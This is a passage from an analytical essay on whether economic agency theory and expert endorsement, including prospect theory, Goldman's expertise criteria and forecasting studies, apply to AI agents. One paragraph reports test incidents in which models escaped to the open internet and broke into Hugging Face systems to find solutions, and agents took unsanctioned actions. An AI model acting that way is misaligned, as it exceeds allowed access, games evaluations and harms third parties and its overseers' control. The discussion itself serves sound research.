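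These contrasts are matters of degree, since employers can't read an employee's mind either. Brunnermeier points out that doctors could prescribe aspirin successfully for seven decades before anyone explained how it works, because its effects were stable and a drug doesn't adapt to the people studying it. Opacity therefore matters most when an agent changes its behaviour in response to being watched. Brunnermeier calls the discussion of economic theory exploratory and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

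The paper also mentions a way for agency theory to handle unknown options. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows only some of the agent's options and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Under Carroll's assumptions, the principal should pay the agent a fixed share of output. The bonus of 25 on a project worth 100 is such a contract, with a share of one quarter. Effort earns the agent 10 after costs, so it will switch to an unknown option only if that also earns it at least 10. Expected output from that option must then be at least 40, of which the principal keeps at least 30.

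This guarantee holds no matter how many options a clever agent discovers, which makes it a stronger defence of agency theory than any Hanson offered. But it holds only if measured output includes everything the principal cares about. The option that costs the principal 500 breaks the guarantee because the loss doesn't appear in the measure. This problem is close to Christiano's original worry about goals that are easy to measure.

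Brunnermeier describes two recent cases in which AI agents went beyond what their principals had allowed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models taking a cybersecurity test had exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the open internet. The models then broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models, to look for solutions to the test. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In both cases the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the figures can't be used to estimate $q$ for an agent in ordinary use.

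## When expert endorsement supports a model beyond its tested range

Hanson preferred established economic theories to newer ideas partly because hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them. Many people who apply such theories to AI can't check them themselves and have to rely on experts. Suppose an economist and an AI researcher disagree about how often a new AI agent will accept a bet with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The economist uses prospect theory and, allowing for some randomness, expects the agent to accept 20 percent of the time. The AI researcher expects it to calculate the payoffs and accept 90 percent of the time. An analyst from neither field has to decide how much weight to give the economist's endorsement of prospect theory.

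### What an endorsement can report

An economist who endorses a model may mean that it has passed many tests, that it scores well on stated criteria such as completeness, or that most economists accept it.

Successful tests of a model are good evidence that it works for agents like those tested. Prospect theory's results with 44 groups of people are a reason to use it on another group of people, but human data alone can't show whether it also works for an AI agent.

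A model's score on a stated criterion has the same limit if it was calculated from human choices. But anyone with enough data on the agent's choices could recalculate the score for the agent, and would then have little need for the endorsement.

Agreement within a profession is the easiest kind of expert endorsement to find, but the least likely to remain informative when a model is applied to agents unlike humans. Economists' agreement on a model is evidence about such an agent only if they would agree less if the model were wrong about it. If they all formed their views by studying people, they would agree just as strongly whether or not the model fit the agent.

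### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use, and the table applies these to the dispute over the gamble.

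| Evidence | The economist | The AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Can explain why people refuse the gamble, but perhaps not why a program would | Can explain how training rewards calculation, but perhaps not how framing affects choice |
| Agreement of other experts | Many colleagues agree, mostly on the basis of human data | Colleagues may all have studied the same few systems |
| Credentials | Certify knowledge of human choice | Certify knowledge of building AI systems |
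| Interests | May have built a career on the theory | May work for the company that sells the agent |
| Track record | Mostly predictions about people | Mostly predictions about what AI systems can do |

Laypeople can rarely check an expert's premises, so Goldman suggests looking at how the experts debate. If the economist answers every objection and the AI researcher answers none, that is some evidence that the economist knows more, though it is weak because a practised debater can give the same impression.

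Experts' interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to detect, because the experts who might confirm or correct a colleague's opinion have it too.

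Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and explains how a layperson can use them. Hardly anyone can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

A layperson could instead try to settle the disputed question directly. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors reject that approach because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. That advantage is unusually small here, since nobody needs training to see whether an agent accepted a gamble. The analyst could ask both experts to predict the agent's answers to 50 gambles and score the predictions the same day. The analyst can't run this test on an agent that nobody has built.

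### When more experts add nothing

Goldman uses probability to show when a second expert's agreement is worth having. Let $H$ be the claim that a model works for a certain agent, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the endorsements of two experts. The evidence for $H$ depends on how much more likely the endorsements are if $H$ is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

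Suppose the first expert endorses 80 percent of models that work and 20 percent of those that don't. That endorsement multiplies the odds that the model works by 4, so an analyst who started at 50 percent moves to 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable expert judges independently and also endorses the model, the odds are multiplied by 4 again and the analyst moves to 94 percent. But if the second expert goes along with the first 90 percent of the time whether or not the model works, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.9 = 1. The analyst stays at 80 percent, however many such followers are added. So a small group of experts who judge independently can provide stronger evidence than a larger group who follow a leader.

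Many economists have tested prospect theory on their own data, so their agreement can be strong evidence that the theory works for people. Once the analyst accepts that it does, further endorsements based on human choices add no evidence about whether it works for the AI agent. Human choices would look the same either way, so the likelihood ratio for each of these economists is 1, however independently they worked. An economist who has tested AI agents, or who has an argument that the prediction depends on constraints rather than psychology, can still add evidence about the agent.

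### Practice and feedback

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career studying the successes of people such as fire commanders while Kahneman had studied mistakes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

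Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers worked out which signs the nurses used, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Someone who had learned the adult signs from thousands of patients would have misread those few in babies, and that experience would have made the mistake harder to notice.

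Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005, is the best-known case where the conditions fail. Kahneman and Klein report that the highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task, because events on that scale are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

The economist in the example learned from people, so may misread the agent's choices as someone trained on adults could misread the babies' symptoms. The AI researcher may see hundreds of AI responses a day and quickly find out which expectations were wrong. That is good practice for predicting what current agents will do on familiar tasks, but it is less useful if the researcher works on coding agents and has never offered one a gamble. New training can also change the cues, as when one round of fine-tuning partly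 removed a language model's tendency to maximise expected payoff. Neither expert has had feedback on agents far more capable than today's, so their long-range predictions are more like those of Tetlock's experts than those of the nurses.

Professionals have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise when they are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal for professionals. Experts find it hard to see where their skill ends, and strong confidence in a judgement is a poor sign that it is right.

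The analyst might use the economist's formula instead of the economist's intuition, which is often wise when predicting what people will do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than professional judgement in 63 studies and less accurate in 8, with no difference in the rest. But their conditions for relying on a formula include a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. A formula calibrated on people may meet neither condition when it is applied to a program.

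### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, a claim that medical researchers tested and rejected. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or the skill to interpret it. Ballantyne argues that this is common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them reliably requires evidence or skills from more than one field.

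Predicting whether an AI agent will accept a gamble draws on both economics and AI research, so an AI researcher isn't automatically the right expert. An AI researcher may not know that choices among gains alone, or among losses alone, reveal almost nothing about loss aversion, and an economist may not know that reversing the order of the options can change a language model's answer. Either could design a test that gives a precise but useless number.

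Ballantyne considers three defences an expert in this position might offer. The economist could argue that AI research has nothing relevant to add, for example because the theory applies to any agent that makes choices, but knowing this requires knowing a fair amount about AI research. The economist could claim to have conclusive evidence already, which is hard to maintain while well-informed people still disagree. Or the economist could argue that the skills of one field work in the other.

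The evidence on transferring skills is mixed. In an experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys shot at an underwater target, some after learning how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it. They knew why the target was not where it seemed to be, so they could adjust. Ballantyne points out that they could not have been sure of adjusting correctly for a liquid with different properties. Similarly, an economist can adjust a prediction about the gamble only by knowing why people refuse it. If the reason is noisy perception of numbers, the economist can ask whether the agent has it too.

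People also apply skills to problems where they don't belong. Experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one child explained that you add in problems like this. Similarly, someone can make up a reference point and use prospect theory to calculate a number for a program that owns nothing.

An expert can sometimes ignore another field with good reason. Ballantyne compares such an expert to a mechanic who has a quick, reliable test for an engine fault and so doesn't need the result of a slower one. An AI researcher who has offered an agent hundreds of varied gambles doesn't need prospect theory to predict its next choice. Ballantyne recommends that experts without such a reason learn the other field, make narrower claims, or work with someone who knows it. Some evidence supports working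 together. According to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review, teams of social scientists with members from several disciplines made better forecasts than other teams.

### How well experts have forecast

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope measured how well academics could predict human behaviour in an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. The experiment's 18 versions offered different payments or appeals, such as a comparison with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 economists and psychologists the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

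The experts' average forecasts were good. They had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by 93 points on average, about 5 percent of a typical score. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and 96 percent of them did worse than the average forecast. Averaging the forecasts of five experts cut the error to 114 points. One economist's opinion is therefore much less reliable than the combined opinion of several, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

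The usual signs of expertise did not identify the better forecasters. Professors with more citations were no more accurate, although the academics had expected them to be. Neither were professors who had published on the topic of a particular version. Students and online workers made larger errors than the academics but were just as good at ranking the versions by effectiveness. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

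Performance on other forecasts was more informative. DellaVigna and Pope used it, along with signs of effort and confidence, to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then beat the academics by 15 percent. An analyst could similarly test the economist and the AI researcher on a few of the agent's choices before trusting their predictions about others.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found similar results in a much larger data set of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was informative but overestimated the effects that researchers were testing. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the particular field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The brief in UCLA Anderson Review also reports that confidence did not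 make forecasts more accurate. However, it reports that having published on a topic did improve social scientists' forecasts, so the value of specialist knowledge probably depends on the task.

All of these studies concern human behaviour or society. For AI, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scoring their predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

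Other forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. On simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent and AI reached 72.6 percent. Their forecast for another benchmark was 20 points too low.

These results test forecasts of AI progress, not behavioural models. Someone can correctly predict how many mathematics problems an AI will solve without knowing whether it will accept a gamble. So Todd's results are not a reason to prefer the AI researcher's 90 percent to the economist's 20. They are a reason to be careful about relying on general reputations, since the superforecasters' skill at geopolitics did not carry over to AI. The leaders also forecast well, which shows that an expert with a stake in the answer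 can still be right.

### What three acceptances do to an endorsement

Suppose the analyst trusts the economist and is 90 percent confident that prospect theory, with its human parameters, describes the agent. The analyst assigns the remaining 10 percent to the AI researcher's model. The analyst then offers the agent the gamble three times, and the agent accepts each time.

The economist's model gives each acceptance a probability of 0.2 and the AI researcher's gives it 0.9. If the answers are independent, Bayes' rule gives

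$$P(\text{human model} \mid \text{three acceptances}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2^3}{0.9 \times 0.2^3 + 0.1 \times 0.9^3} = \frac{0.0072}{0.0801} \approx 0.09.$$

Three answers have almost reversed the analyst's opinion. Even someone who started out 99 percent confident in the human model would end at about 52 percent. A single refusal at the start would instead have raised the analyst's confidence in that model from 90 percent to nearly 99. The calculation assumes that one of the two models is right. If half of the 10 percent assigned to the AI researcher's model went to the possibility that the agent chooses by a coin flip, the human model would end at about 14 percent.

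The assumption of independence matters much more. With their randomness switched off, some AI systems always give the same answer to the same question. The second and third acceptances would then be certain under both models, so they would add no evidence, just as an expert who copies a colleague adds none. The table shows the analyst's confidence in the human model if the answers are independent, if there is an even chance that the agent repeats its first answer, and if it always does.

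| Acceptances so far | Independent answers | Even chance of repeating | Always repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 31% | 56% | 67% |
| Three | 9% | 53% | 67% |

Randomness alone does not solve the problem. The agent might accept all three times because "accept" came first in the list of options. If all three questions are in one conversation, it can also see that it accepted before and may try to be consistent. The answers can be related and still count as independent in the relevant sense. An agent that likes gambles will accept most of them, and the analyst wants to find that out. The answers are independent if a later one could have shown that the first was misleading. To make that more likely, the analyst can start new conversations, reverse the options, and change the wording and the stakes. Someone who only wants to know how the agent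 will answer this exact question can just repeat it.

A few well-chosen tests can therefore outweigh a strong endorsement. Deferring to experts matters most when nobody can run the tests, because the agent doesn't exist yet or the choice being modelled is too expensive or dangerous to stage.

### How far to defer without a test

The best argument for deference is that outsiders often overrate their reasons for treating a case as an exception. Almost anyone can think of a way in which AI differs from people, but only someone who knows the model can tell whether the difference affects its prediction. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, report that dismissive opinions of scientists were most common among people who lacked basic knowledge of scientific method. In a related pattern, the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who know little about a subject also lack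 the knowledge to notice their mistakes. This gives some support to Hanson's view that those who call AI radically different carry the burden of argument.

Suppose an established model fails for 10 of every 100 new kinds of target. A critic objects in 8 of those 10 cases, but also in 36 of the 90 where the model works. Only 8 of the critic's 44 objections, or 18 percent, are right. Although the critic identifies most of the failures, an analyst who hears an objection should still expect the model to work.

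But the conclusion depends on how often established models fail. If they fail for 50 of every 100 new targets, the same critic's objections are right 40 times and wrong 20 times, or correct two thirds of the time. Economists know roughly how often their models fail when applied to a different group of people. They have much less experience applying them to new kinds of mind, and human theories of choice have already failed in several tests on language models.

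The best argument against deference is that the experts have had little feedback on the kind of agent in question, and most of their evidence comes from people. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further, arguing that experts in general have much the same biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is too sweeping, since the academics in the key-pressing experiment predicted the size of the effects better than the students did. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a narrower objection. It asks who decides that a topic belongs to one group of experts, and criticises Ballantyne for overlooking the benefits outsiders can bring. Neither economists nor AI researchers have an obvious claim to the behaviour of AI agents.

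I think the case for deferring to an economist is stronger when they can show that a prediction follows from a budget or a market rule than when it depends on psychology, such as how an agent weighs a loss. Outsiders often miss the consequences of budgets and market rules, and the economist's experience of working them out doesn't depend on the buyers being human.
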